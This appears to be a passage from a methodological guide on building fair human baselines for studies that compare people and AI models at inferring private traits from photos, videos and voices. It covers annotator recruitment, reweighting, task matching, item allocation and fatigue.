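Skill also varies widely among the players of a single game. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, ran a free geolocation game with about 740,000 registered users. For locations in Canada, the top 15% of players scored nearly ten times as high as the bottom 15%. If researchers recruit from such a site without recording skill, their human baseline mostly reflects who happened to sign up.

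The most relevant experts for privacy are investigators rather than players, because investigators work with ordinary photos that people post. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at geolocating outdoor photos. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* at Bellingcat, which is known for investigations based on public sources. They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

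### What assistance adds

Comparing unaided people with an unaided model leaves out the most realistic case, a stalker who uses a model. Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024) made an early attempt to test assisted people in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*. They recruited 60 people on a university campus, with an average age of 25, and randomly assigned them either Microsoft's Bing search engine or Bing Chat, which ran on a language model. Participants had two minutes to identify each of six Street View locations and could earn up to 5,000 points for each.

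Participants with ordinary search did better, averaging 3,189 points against 2,725 with the chatbot (p = 0.041). This result is now mainly of historical interest because the researchers ruled out searching by image, so participants had to describe what they saw in words. Today's models can examine the photo directly. The analysis also left out five participants who never used their search tool, leaving 29 in the search group and 26 in the chatbot group. If the groups started out equal in size, four of the five came from the chatbot group, and removing them could have affected the comparison.

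Random assignment is still the right method, because it prevents keen or experienced people from choosing the better tool. But the study has no group without a search tool, so it shows the difference between two kinds of help, but not how much either of them adds.

A fuller design would test people alone, people with a search engine, people with a model, and the model alone on the same items. Suppose their accuracies are 30%, 40%, 65% and 60%. The model then adds 25 points to the accuracy of a person with a search engine, which measures the added risk from a curious stranger. The person adds 5 points to the model's accuracy, which indicates whether a company that profiles millions of people automatically would gain much by hiring staff to check the results. If assisted people scored below the model alone, they would be replacing its correct answers more often than they fixed its wrong ones.

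### Unbalanced pools

After choosing a population, researchers have to find annotators who resemble it. Annotators in this field are mostly young and well educated, as they were in the everyday-video study.

Such a pool can do worse on some traits than people in general would. A 23-year-old may never have been in a solicitor's office or a machine shop, and may know little about what a kitchen costs. Gender can matter when the clues are products or clothes that mainly men or mainly women buy. Region and culture matter for nearly every trait. In Germany and Norway, for instance, married people usually wear their wedding ring on the right hand, so an annotator from Britain who sees a married person's bare left hand may answer "single".

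Whether annotators should share the media owners' culture depends on the privacy threat being studied. Annotators standing in for a stalker in the same town should know the area, but local annotators would overstate what a data broker's staff abroad could work out. Researchers can recruit both groups and report their results separately, which also shows how much of the model's lead over outsiders comes from local knowledge that neighbours already have.

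When the pool doesn't match the target population, reweighting can sometimes correct the average. Suppose 100 annotators guess owners' occupations. Ninety are under 35 and average 40% accuracy, and the other ten are 35 or older and average 60%. The pool's average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42%, so a model that scores 48% is six points ahead.

However, only 40% of adults in the target population are under 35. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool, which is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, for the younger group and 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, for the older group. With these weights, the same answers average 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52%, which puts people four points ahead of the model.

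The correction makes the result less precise, because ten people now account for 60% of it. The effective number of annotators measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it estimates how many equally weighted people would give an average about as precise. Suppose also that individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points within each age group. With *y* younger and *o* older annotators, the 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × 15 × √(0.4²/*y* + 0.6²/*o*).

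| Younger and older annotators | Weight of one older annotator compared with one younger | Effective number of annotators | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 1 | 100 | ±2.9 |
| 90 and 10 | 13.5 | 26 | ±5.7 |
| 98 and 2 | 73.5 | 5.5 | ±12.5 |

With 60 older annotators, the range around the human baseline of 52% runs from 49.1% to 54.9%, so people are ahead of the model's 48%. With ten, it runs from 46.3% to 57.7%, and the comparison is undecided. With two, the weights are useless, because if one person had scored 80% instead of 60%, the whole baseline would have risen by six points. The margin of ±12.5 points is also too narrow in that case, since researchers can't learn from two people how much older adults differ. Weighting can't make up for having no older annotators at all. These margins cover only the uncertainty from which annotators happened to take part, and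 the choice of photos adds more.

Weighting on several characteristics at once splits the participants into small groups. Two age groups, two genders, two levels of education and four regions give 32 combinations, so a pool of 60 averages fewer than two people per combination. It is better to balance only one or two characteristics that plausibly affect how accurately people infer the traits being tested.

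Weights also correct only for traits that researchers have measured. A 60-year-old who does paid tasks online every day may be much better at spotting details on a screen than other people of that age. Researchers should therefore publish each group's accuracy and size along with the weighted average. Readers interested in a different population can then apply their own weights.

### Recruiting and checking annotators

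Quotas remove most of the need for weights. Researchers decide in advance how many people they want from each group and close a group once it is full. Young, educated people usually fill their places first, so researchers have to keep the study open for the others or reach them another way. *SPHERE* suggests working with organisations that already have contact with the people the study needs. For a privacy study, that could mean an association of private investigators or a local community centre.

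Screening should match the role that annotators play. *GAIN* (2026), which tests how language models decide when a rule conflicts with a goal, recruited crowd workers aged 23 or older with work experience and excluded students. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, used experts, 74.4% of whom had doctorates, and matched each person's field to the questions. It also reports the experts' fields and countries, so readers can judge what "expert" means.

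Other studies screen for reliability. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, accepted workers on the recruitment site Prolific only if earlier clients had approved 95% to 100% of their work. It also used test questions on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly. In a privacy study, test questions that require the same skill as the real items can raise the human score, because they exclude people who are bad at reading photos. If the baseline represents a casual stranger, checks should test for attention and understanding of the instructions, not for skill at the task.

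Pay affects effort. The labelling study paid $12 an hour, and raised the payment when the work took longer than expected. A flat fee per item rewards speed, so a bonus for each correct answer comes closer to what motivates a stalker or an investigator. Experts may also need paid time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, paid its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. An investigator who has to locate photos from an unfamiliar country could prepare the same way.

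Asking annotators about their local knowledge takes little time. They can state where they have lived and which languages they read, then answer a short quiz, for example on which supermarket chains operate in the region. If the target population includes outsiders, the quiz should sort annotators into groups rather than exclude anyone. After each item, annotators should also say whether they recognised the place or the owner, because someone who grew up on the street in the photo is remembering the answer rather than inferring it.

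Covert use of AI by annotators is the hardest problem to rule out, and it makes the human baseline partly a measurement of models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. Suppose unaided people score 40% and the model scores 70%. If 34% of annotators copied the model's answers, the human average would rise to about 50%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20.

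Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of such studies, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

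Writing style can't reveal AI use when the annotator only ticks an income bracket. Other safeguards also work less well with photos. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had crowd workers label posts about well-being. It prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text, but it acknowledges that no protocol can fully exclude AI use. With a photo, an annotator can point a phone at the screen and ask a model about it without the software detecting anything. Verifying a phone number, as Song and colleagues did, shows that a person has an account but not where their answers come from.

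A more informative check is to have some annotators work under supervision, without their phones, and compare their accuracy with that of remote annotators from the same population. If the remote group does much better, AI use is a likely reason. Researchers can also look more closely at any annotator who keeps making the same unusual mistakes as one particular model. In Jay and colleagues' geolocation study, people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.196, so the two tended to go wrong on different images. Researchers should set the rule for excluding people before they see anyone's accuracy. Otherwise they may remove the most skilled annotators for doing as well as a machine.

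Annotators should also be able to admit to using AI without losing their pay, or few will. Researchers need to tell them exactly what they may use, because many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the results, and someone allowed to search the web may get help from a model without looking for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which resources people had during a baseline test. In a privacy study, that statement should cover AI answers in search results as well as chatbots.

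## Giving people and models the same task

Even well-chosen annotators give a misleading human baseline if their task differs from the model's. Some differences are unavoidable, since a person can't take in 15 video frames at once and a model can't lean closer to the screen. Researchers therefore have to decide what to match. They can give people and models the same evidence to learn which infers more from it, or give each what it would have in a real attack to learn which is the greater threat. The two comparisons may have different winners, so a study should state which one it makes.

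### The parts of a task

Some models in the everyday-video study received 15 frames instead of the video. Evenly spaced frames are about 1.7 seconds apart in a video of median length (25.6 seconds), but about six minutes apart in the longest video (an hour and a half). A street sign that stays on screen for three seconds will almost certainly appear in the frames from the median-length video, but probably not in those from the longest. Zhang and colleagues also excluded audio from their analysis, yet one annotator mentioned using sounds as clues, so some people may have heard a dialect that the models could not.

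The choice of input can change whether people or models score higher. With the full video, Alibaba's qwen-vl-max scored 37.27% on location and 35.65% on education, while people scored 31.12% and 38.01%. With evenly spaced frames, the model fell to 25.69% on location and rose to 42.86% on education. It therefore beat people on location only with the video, and on education only with the frames.

A fair comparison needs two groups of annotators. One sees the same frames as the model, in order and without sound, and the other watches the whole video with sound. Suppose the model scores 40% on the frames, the first group 30% and the second 42%. The model would be better than people at inferring traits from the frames, but slightly worse than people who watch the whole video.

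People and models should both start from the original file, but they may still not get the same detail. Some models shrink every image to a few hundred pixels across, and people can lose detail on a phone screen. Annotators should be able to enlarge, pause and replay the media, and researchers should record the annotators' screen sizes. The model should get the highest resolution it accepts, plus enlarged crops if people can zoom.

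People and models need the same question, though not necessarily in the same words. Anything that affects which answer is correct should be identical, such as whether "location" means the owner's home or the place in the video. Format instructions can differ, because a model may need to be told to reply with a single letter, while a person can click a button. Zhang and colleagues told the models to identify their visual evidence before reaching a conclusion, whereas annotators explained their reasoning after each answer. Listing the evidence first might change the answer, so the order should be the same for both.

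People often know more than they can put into words, so a test's answer options matter. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested this with distorted voice commands that speech-recognition software could understand. In an earlier study, no listener had managed to write the commands down, and the researchers called them unintelligible to people. In five experiments with 100 recruits each, Lepori and Firestone gave listeners easier ways to respond. Listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple sums spoken in the distorted voice.

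An annotator might recognise a region in a list without being able to type its name. Location was the only free-text question in the everyday-video study, and the only one that annotators ever answered with "unknown". But a list can make guessing easier, so people and models should get the same list, with the options shuffled.

The answer format can also hide a model's ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on one occasion. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, summarises Firestone's view that a "species-fair" comparison has to allow for the machine's constraints. For example, a model may fail to reply in the required format even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer. Researchers should check for such failures before counting them as wrong inferences.

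A time limit for people has no direct equivalent for a model. The closest is a limit on how much text the model may process or produce, which Zhang and colleagues set at 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). People should have enough time that hardly anyone runs out, unless the threat being studied is someone taking a quick glance. The finalists in the GeoGuessr comparison had only one minute per round. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how long people were allowed and, for full credit, how long they took on a typical question.

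Web search should be available to both people and models or to neither. In the study of voices, listeners could use search engines and language models, so their scores don't measure what people can infer from a voice unaided. A study of inference should block reverse image search for both, even if it allows web search, because a reverse image search may lead straight to the owner's profile, where the answer is written down.

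A model's prompt may contain no solved examples (zero-shot) or one (one-shot). People can also get solved examples, or practice items with feedback, and they sometimes get more help than the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Lampinen on comparisons in which people receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models are tested zero-shot.

The simplest way to match the task is to show people and models the same solved examples, taken from owners who don't appear in the test. Examples also indicate which answers are common, so if every owner in a small set is a student, both will be more inclined to guess "student". Neither should get feedback during the test, because an annotator would apply it to the next item, whereas a model usually starts each item afresh.

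### The HumanVQA experiment

In their HumanVQA experiment, Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions alone can change a human score. They took 96 items from each of ten existing sets of questions about images, 960 in total, and reduced each item to the correct answer and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%.

The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or until the participant moved on. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. Combining these options gave four conditions. A patch of visual noise followed every image.

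Of the 153 participants, 100 worked online, 20 worked in person, and 33 took part in a follow-up with more answer options. The main results come from the online group. Each online participant matched the size of a box on the screen to a credit card, to control the physical size of the images, and then answered 240 items. Different participants saw the same item under different conditions, so each item received between four and nine answers per condition.

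| Condition | Image | Question | People's accuracy (%) | Models ahead, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After | 66.9 | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7 | 13 |
| Free viewing | Own pace | After | 75.8 | 7 |
| Guided search | Own pace | Before and after | 81.0 | 6 |

(Kang and colleagues report the number of models ahead for the first and last conditions. The other two counts follow from their list of model accuracies.)

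Viewing time made a larger difference than seeing the question first. When the question came only after the image, people scored 8.8 points higher if they viewed the image at their own pace than if they only glimpsed it. Seeing the question first added another 5.2 points when they viewed at their own pace, but only 1.8 when they had just a glimpse. In RealWorldQA, one of the ten sets, the best and worst conditions were 24.4 points apart. The image's physical size mattered much less, with 2.7 points between the smallest and the largest.

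Seven of the 20 models beat people in some conditions but not in others. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

In the follow-up, participants answered 192 of the items with their original two to five options. Their accuracy in guided search was 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for the same items with two options. The models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points. The effect of the viewing conditions hardly changed. However, a study that gave people two options and models four, or the reverse, would create a large gap from the format alone.

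The questions in the V\* set concern small details in large photos. Its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but in guided search, Kang and colleagues' participants, who could not zoom in, scored 60.6%, not far above guessing. On one V\* item, 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that the details may have been too small to make out on a screen of fixed size.

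Even guided search doesn't measure the best that people can do. Participants could look for up to 50 seconds but reached that limit in only 14 trials. The median viewing time in the self-paced conditions was between 1.8 and 2.7 seconds. Participants earned $14 an hour, and a bonus for correct answers might have made them look longer.

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition, because it is the closest to how models are tested. They call it a reference rather than a ceiling on human ability. People and models should have the same items, options and scoring. If the answer depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom or see the image at full resolution, or else the report should label their score as limited by the display. The report should also state:

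- how long the image was visible and when the question appeared
- the image's size and resolution, and the viewing distance
- the response format
- how many people answered each item, and how far they agreed.

### What carries over to hidden traits

The HumanVQA items are ordinary visual questions whose answers are in the image. A hidden trait has to be inferred, and an annotator who has found every visible clue may still not know what the clues imply.

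The protocol carries over well. Annotators should know which traits to infer before they look, and should have time to search. Being able to zoom in is probably even more important for hidden traits, because the best clue to a person's home town may be the phone number on a van in the background. The warning about weak baselines also applies, since a model that beats hurried annotators may not beat careful ones.

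The sizes of these effects don't carry over to trait inference, so adding 14 points to a published income baseline because the annotators were rushed wouldn't make it fair. More time helps only if the media contain evidence of the trait. Otherwise, it may just let annotators build a more elaborate stereotype. Showing the question first should also matter less, because trait studies usually ask the same questions about every owner, so annotators know them by the second item.

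The tasks also need different viewing times. In the HolmesEye study, people took more than 11 minutes over each set of ten photos and could look things up. People can see whether a cup is on a table in a few seconds, but they need longer to find out where a supermarket chain has branches. HumanVQA also required a choice between fixed options, so it doesn't show when people would rather answer "unknown".

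### Unequal effort

Researchers usually work much harder to get a good score from the model than from the human annotators. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tried seven models, eight prompts and three ways of choosing frames. Their annotators received the instructions and answered each item once, and the article mentions no practice round.

The next table shows how much the prompt alone can change a model's results. The model figures all come from one model and give its accuracy on the items it answered. Zhang and colleagues label the model gpt-4o, but one of the eight rows in their table is identical to their results for qwen-vl-max. The last column covers all seven traits, including gender and marital status, on which the model beat people with every prompt.

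| Prompt | Age (%) | Education (%) | Income (%) | Location (%) | Occupation (%) | Traits on which the model beats people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 46.27 | 35.53 | 16.51 | 36.34 | 32.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 55.31 | 39.92 | 9.48 | 44.42 | 42.87 | 5 of 7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning and role-play | 56.27 | 40.02 | 9.29 | 45.88 | 44.75 | 6 of 7 |
| One solved example | 55.43 | 46.14 | 14.09 | 25.09 | 34.44 | 4 of 7 |
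| People | 55.69 | 38.01 | 22.76 | 31.12 | 29.88 | |

With the plain request, the model leads people by an average of 2.6 points across the seven traits. Choosing the best of the eight prompts separately for each trait increases the lead to 10.0 points. Part of that gain may be luck, because the prompts were chosen and scored on the same videos.

The solved example may also have influenced particular answers. It gave the owner's education as a bachelor's degree and the location as "unknown". With the example, accuracy rose by 10.6 points on education and fell by 11.3 on location, although the fall was not statistically significant.

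Kang and colleagues averaged each model's results over up to five prompts rather than choosing the best prompt. The average is a better match for an average person, but it understates what an attacker who tests several prompts could achieve.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* treats poor test conditions as the same problem for models and people. Poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is, while too little time, poor tools or weak incentives lower the human baseline and make the model's risk look greater. Yet even the standard's invented sample reports describe more effort for models than for people. In one, six researchers spend eight weeks getting the best out of the models, while in another, the experts who provide the human baseline take an eight-hour test, with bonuses for high scores.

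### Matching effort or measuring untrained people

The argument for matching effort is that a gap between people and models may otherwise reflect the testing procedure instead of ability. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to keep conditions, instructions and procedures as close as possible. They show why by revisiting an experiment that Ullman and colleagues published in 2016.

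Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photos step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered the share of people who were right by 0.71 on average. Machine-vision systems tested on the same images showed a drop of only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that the systems lacked features that people use.

But the crops marked the limit of human recognition, and there was no reason for a machine's limit to be the same. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network choosing the crops, the network's accuracy fell by 0.99. The original experiment was unfair even though people and machines saw the same images, because only people had selected them. A prompt that researchers have refined on a model and then give to annotators unchanged could be unfair in the same way.

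Training a model for a task can also give it a skill that works only under narrow conditions. In another of their experiments, Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an outline was closed. It scored 99.95%, compared with 88.39% for people. When they changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy dropped almost to chance, while people shown white lines instead of black scored 90.52%. A model tuned on one set of owners may similarly lose some of its advantage over people when tested on another set.

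The argument for testing untrained people is that someone who scrolls past a stranger's video hasn't practised on solved examples, so a trained group would overstate what such a viewer can infer. Tuning a model, however, is a realistic part of an attack, because a company can refine a prompt once and use it on millions of videos, whereas it would have to train every new employee. A study of what that company could learn may therefore be right to compare a tuned model with untrained members of the public.

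It is impossible to give people and models perfectly equal training. Funke and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of experience to a test. An adult has spent decades guessing strangers' ages and jobs, while a large model has learned from more pictures and text than any person could ever see.

Funke and colleagues want to know how human and machine vision differ, and testing people and models under unequal conditions makes the answer unreliable. Their argument applies just as strongly to claims that models have superhuman abilities. It applies less strongly to the narrower claim that a company with a tuned model can find out more than a casual viewer. An unequal comparison can support that claim, provided researchers don't present it as evidence about ability.

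A study can answer both questions if it sets some owners aside for preparation. Researchers refine their prompts on those owners' videos, and one group of annotators practises on the same videos with feedback. A second group gets only the instructions. Researchers then test each group once on new owners' videos, and test the model on the same videos once with the plain prompt and once with the refined one.

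Suppose untrained people score 30% and trained people 38%, while the model scores 35% with a plain prompt and 45% with a refined one. The model leads untrained people by 5 points with the plain prompt, and trained people by 7 points with the refined one. Comparing the refined prompt with untrained people gives a lead of 15 points, but 10 of those points come from refining the prompt, and the people received no equivalent preparation.

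## Assigning items and limiting fatigue

Researchers have to decide which items each annotator answers, in what order, and how many in one sitting. People tire too quickly to answer the thousands of items a model can, so researchers usually test them on only some of the items or divide the items among many annotators.

### Three ways to divide the items

In a complete design, every annotator answers every item. Scores therefore don't depend on who was assigned easier items, but the test can only be as long as one person has time to complete.

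In a random design, each annotator answers a random selection of items. This is easy to set up, and a few dropouts do little harm, but some items get many more answers than others.

In a block design, researchers divide the items into sets and assign them to annotators in advance, so that every item receives about the same number of answers. The annotators' sets should overlap. If Ana and Ben both answer set 1, and Ben and Mei both answer set 2, researchers can compare Ana with Mei through Ben. This helps them tell a skilled annotator from one who had easy items. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used six overlapping blocks to test whether people can tell from a short clip if two speakers already know each other.

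### A worked allocation

Suppose a test has 120 videos from 120 owners, with five questions about each video, for a total of 600 items. The researchers want eight annotators per item, so they need 4,800 answers. In a pilot, people take about three minutes per video, and their accuracy holds steady for 45 minutes. Each annotator can therefore do one session of 15 videos, or 75 items, and the researchers need 4,800 / 75 = 64 annotators. If 15% of recruits are likely to quit or fail the attention checks, the researchers would need to recruit 64 / 0.85, which rounds up to 76.

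In a random design, each of the 64 annotators gets a random 15 of the 120 videos. Each video gets eight annotators on average, but about four videos will have three or fewer and about six will have 13 or more. Software can even this out by favouring the videos with the fewest answers so far.

For a block design, the researchers could split the videos into 24 sets of five and give each annotator three sets, in varying combinations. With 64 annotators, that makes 64 × 3 = 192 assignments, enough for exactly eight annotators per set.

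A complete design would need only eight people, each working for six hours. The total working time is 48 hours either way, but the eight would probably be exhausted by the end, and they are too few to represent a population well.

### Why extra annotators can't replace owners

Suppose each owner contributes one item, and 80% of people get the item right for the easy half of owners but only 20% do for the hard half. The true human accuracy over all such owners is 50%, but a small test may by chance include too many easy or hard ones.

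The standard error of the human score is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. With *n* owners and *k* annotators per owner, it is √(0.09/*n* + 0.16/(*nk*)). The first term comes from the choice of owners and the second from chance in people's answers, so adding annotators per owner shrinks only the second.

| Owners | Annotators per owner | Answers | Standard error (points) |
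|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 |

With ten owners, a hundred times as many answers hardly improves the result. Spreading 600 answers over 100 owners instead of ten cuts the error by almost two thirds. (The formula leaves out differences in skill between annotators. Those add an error that does shrink with more people.)

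Assigning one annotator to each owner gives the most precise average, but then researchers can't take a majority vote or tell a hard item from a careless answer. Most studies therefore collect several answers per item.

Adding videos from the same owners helps less than adding new owners, because a home that looks expensive in one video usually looks expensive in the next. If each owner contributes *m* videos and the results on two videos from the same owner have a correlation of *r*, then *N* videos give about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With ten videos from each of ten owners and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 videos give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

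### Repeated owners and unmatched items

An annotator who sees two items from the same owner can carry information from one to the other. If one video shows a hospital badge and another shows only the owner's kitchen, an annotator who has seen both will answer "nurse" for the kitchen video and get credit for an answer that video doesn't support. A model that receives each video separately can't do this. Mistakes carry over too, so one misreading can lead to wrong answers on several items.

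In the everyday-video study, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator ten videos from ten different owners. Girard and colleagues went further and let no person appear in more than one clip. If the attacker would see an owner's whole feed, researchers should present all of the owner's media together to both people and models, as the HolmesEye study did with sets of ten photos.

The model's score also has to come from the items that people answered. Suppose a model scores 50% on a full dataset and people score 55% on a fifth of it. If that fifth is easier than the rest and the model scores 60% on it, the model is ahead by five percentage points, even though comparing the first two scores would put people ahead. Choosing the fifth at random makes a large mismatch in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule it out.

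The 600 sets of answers that Zhang and colleagues collected would cover only about 100 of the 508 videos, and the published human percentages don't match a total of 600. For gender, the results table gives 67.07%, but 402 correct answers out of 600 would be 67.00% and 403 would be 67.17%. All seven percentages match a total of 492 sets, if the location figure excludes "unknown" answers. That would be six sets for each of 82 videos, so the human baseline may cover only about a sixth of the dataset. If the model scores cover all 508 videos, people and the model were scored on different sets of videos. Researchers can correct this with little work by rescoring the model's existing answers on only the videos that people judged.

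### Fifty listeners and three speakers

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in their study of voices, using many listeners but very few speakers. They picked three of their 80 composite speakers at random, and each of 50 listeners profiled all three. Each speaker had at least six audio clips, some with speech and some with only background sound. Listeners inferred 12 traits per speaker, giving 36 answers per listener and 1,800 in all.

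The listeners could replay the clips and use search engines. According to the main text, they could also use language models to look things up, but according to an appendix, they could not use them to generate the descriptions. Their average age was 24.2, 80% were men, and 72% had a master's degree or doctorate. None described their English as native, although one of the traits was the speaker's English accent, with options such as Scottish and Irish.

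Their competitor was Gifts, a system in which a language model directs an audio model. The language model suggests what to listen for, then checks each conclusion by giving the audio model true-or-false questions about the clip. It then combines the results across each speaker's clips.

| Trait | People, three speakers | Gifts, three speakers | Gifts, all 80 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 88.2 | 100 | 92.3 |
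| Gender | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accent | 30.7 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| Health | 75.3 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Habits | 41.7 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| Personality | 43.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Social preference | 44.7 | 91.7 | 78.7 |
| Social class | 88.0 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| Income | 85.3 | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| Occupation | 65.3 | 91.7 | 82.9 |
| Education | 85.9 | 92.2 | 86.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 100 | 95.7 |
| Average | 67.3 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

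Gifts outscored the listeners by an average of 22.5 points out of 100. Scoring allowed partial credit except on gender and marital status, which required an exact match. Gifts took 8.2 minutes for all three speakers, including network delays, while listeners reported taking 34.7 minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that models surpass human accuracy in much less time. The time saving is plausible for any set of speakers, but the accuracy result is based on only three speakers.

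With three speakers, a single run of a model can score only 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100 on marital status. Three of the five systems scored 66.7 and the other two scored 100, a difference of one speaker. Scores also depend on which speakers are chosen. As the last column of the table shows, Gifts scored 13 points higher on social preference with these three speakers than with all 80, and 12 points lower on accent. Nobody knows how much people's scores would have changed, because no listener heard the other 77 speakers.

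Fifty listeners are enough to estimate fairly well how such listeners do on these three speakers, but the results are much less informative about speakers in general. If people and Gifts were equally good overall, and so equally likely to do better on any given speaker, Gifts would still lead on all three one time in eight. The speakers' traits were also combined at random, so one odd combination could make a listener who sensibly inferred income from occupation wrong about a third of the sample.

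Fifty listeners who each heard three speakers could have covered 75 speakers with two listeners per speaker, or 30 speakers with five. Both plans would have taken the same amount of listening.

### Telling fatigue from other changes

Fatigue is a temporary loss of ability caused by working on a task, and it passes with rest. Annotators' answers can also change during a session for other reasons, which need different remedies.

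| Cause | What happens | A sign that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The annotator becomes less able to do the task | Accuracy falls as the session goes on and recovers after rest |
| Carelessness | The annotator doesn't try, sometimes from the first item | Failed attention checks or impossibly fast answers |
| Boredom | The annotator could still do the task but loses interest | Accuracy recovers with a bonus or a change of task |
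| Practice | The annotator gets better or quicker | Time per item falls while accuracy rises or holds steady |
| Drift in standards | The annotator gives some answer more or less readily than before | Answers to repeated items shift in one direction, such as from "middle" to "high" income |

Practice, fatigue, boredom and carelessness often overlap. Gains from practice can hide the effect of fatigue on average performance, and tired or bored people often become careless partway through. Speed alone is a poor way to tell these effects apart, because practice, boredom and carelessness all make people faster.

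### What happens to accuracy in long sessions

Some of the clearest evidence that accuracy declines comes from a very monotonous task. In *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015), 25 students each decided 1,000 times whether two photos showed the same person, seeing each of 200 pairs five times. Accuracy fell from 78.6% around the first break to 72.9% around the fourth.

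Nearly all of the decline came from pairs that showed different people, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 60.2%. The students had developed a growing response bias toward answering "same person". They also became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, even after the researchers allowed for this bias. Correct answers got faster, from an average of 3.5 seconds around the first break to 2.2 seconds around the fourth.

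The students had a five-minute break after every 200 trials, but they did no better than an earlier group without enforced breaks. In a second experiment, moving people to another room didn't stop the decline either. Since rest didn't help, boredom or drift may have contributed to the decline as much as fatigue.

Professionals at work show a different pattern. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 specialists who examined breast X-rays from about 1.07 million women in England. The share of women in whom they detected cancer didn't fall over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

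The specialists became more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that they may have started to require more evidence before recalling a woman, which would be drift in standards. Two specialists examined each woman's X-rays, and they worked through many of the batches in opposite orders. Recall rates fell over the session for both, so the decline can't be due to easier cases at the end of a batch.

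Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that, of 608 studies on declining attention in a medical database, only four took place in real working conditions. Two of the four, one on radar and one on airport baggage, found no decline. Another, on wartime radar operators, found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. A Norwegian study of breast screening found that cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by more.

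Crowd workers' accuracy can also be stable over time. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed image tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk over periods of three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for describing images, and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them.

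These workers could stop whenever they liked, so anyone who felt tired could leave before making mistakes. People who disliked the work may never have completed 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also measured accuracy over each worker's whole time on the task, which could last weeks. A drop in accuracy at the end of each day's work might not show up in such an average.

The results were less reassuring in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, where Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give. The students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

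The students worked faster in later batches, but the largest gain in speed came before agreement started to fall. The time between the students' labels was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers link the longer gaps to tests and assignment deadlines. The labelling tool hid each student's answers from the others, but students who worked at the same time may have been sitting together and talking. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since all three students can choose the same wrong answer.

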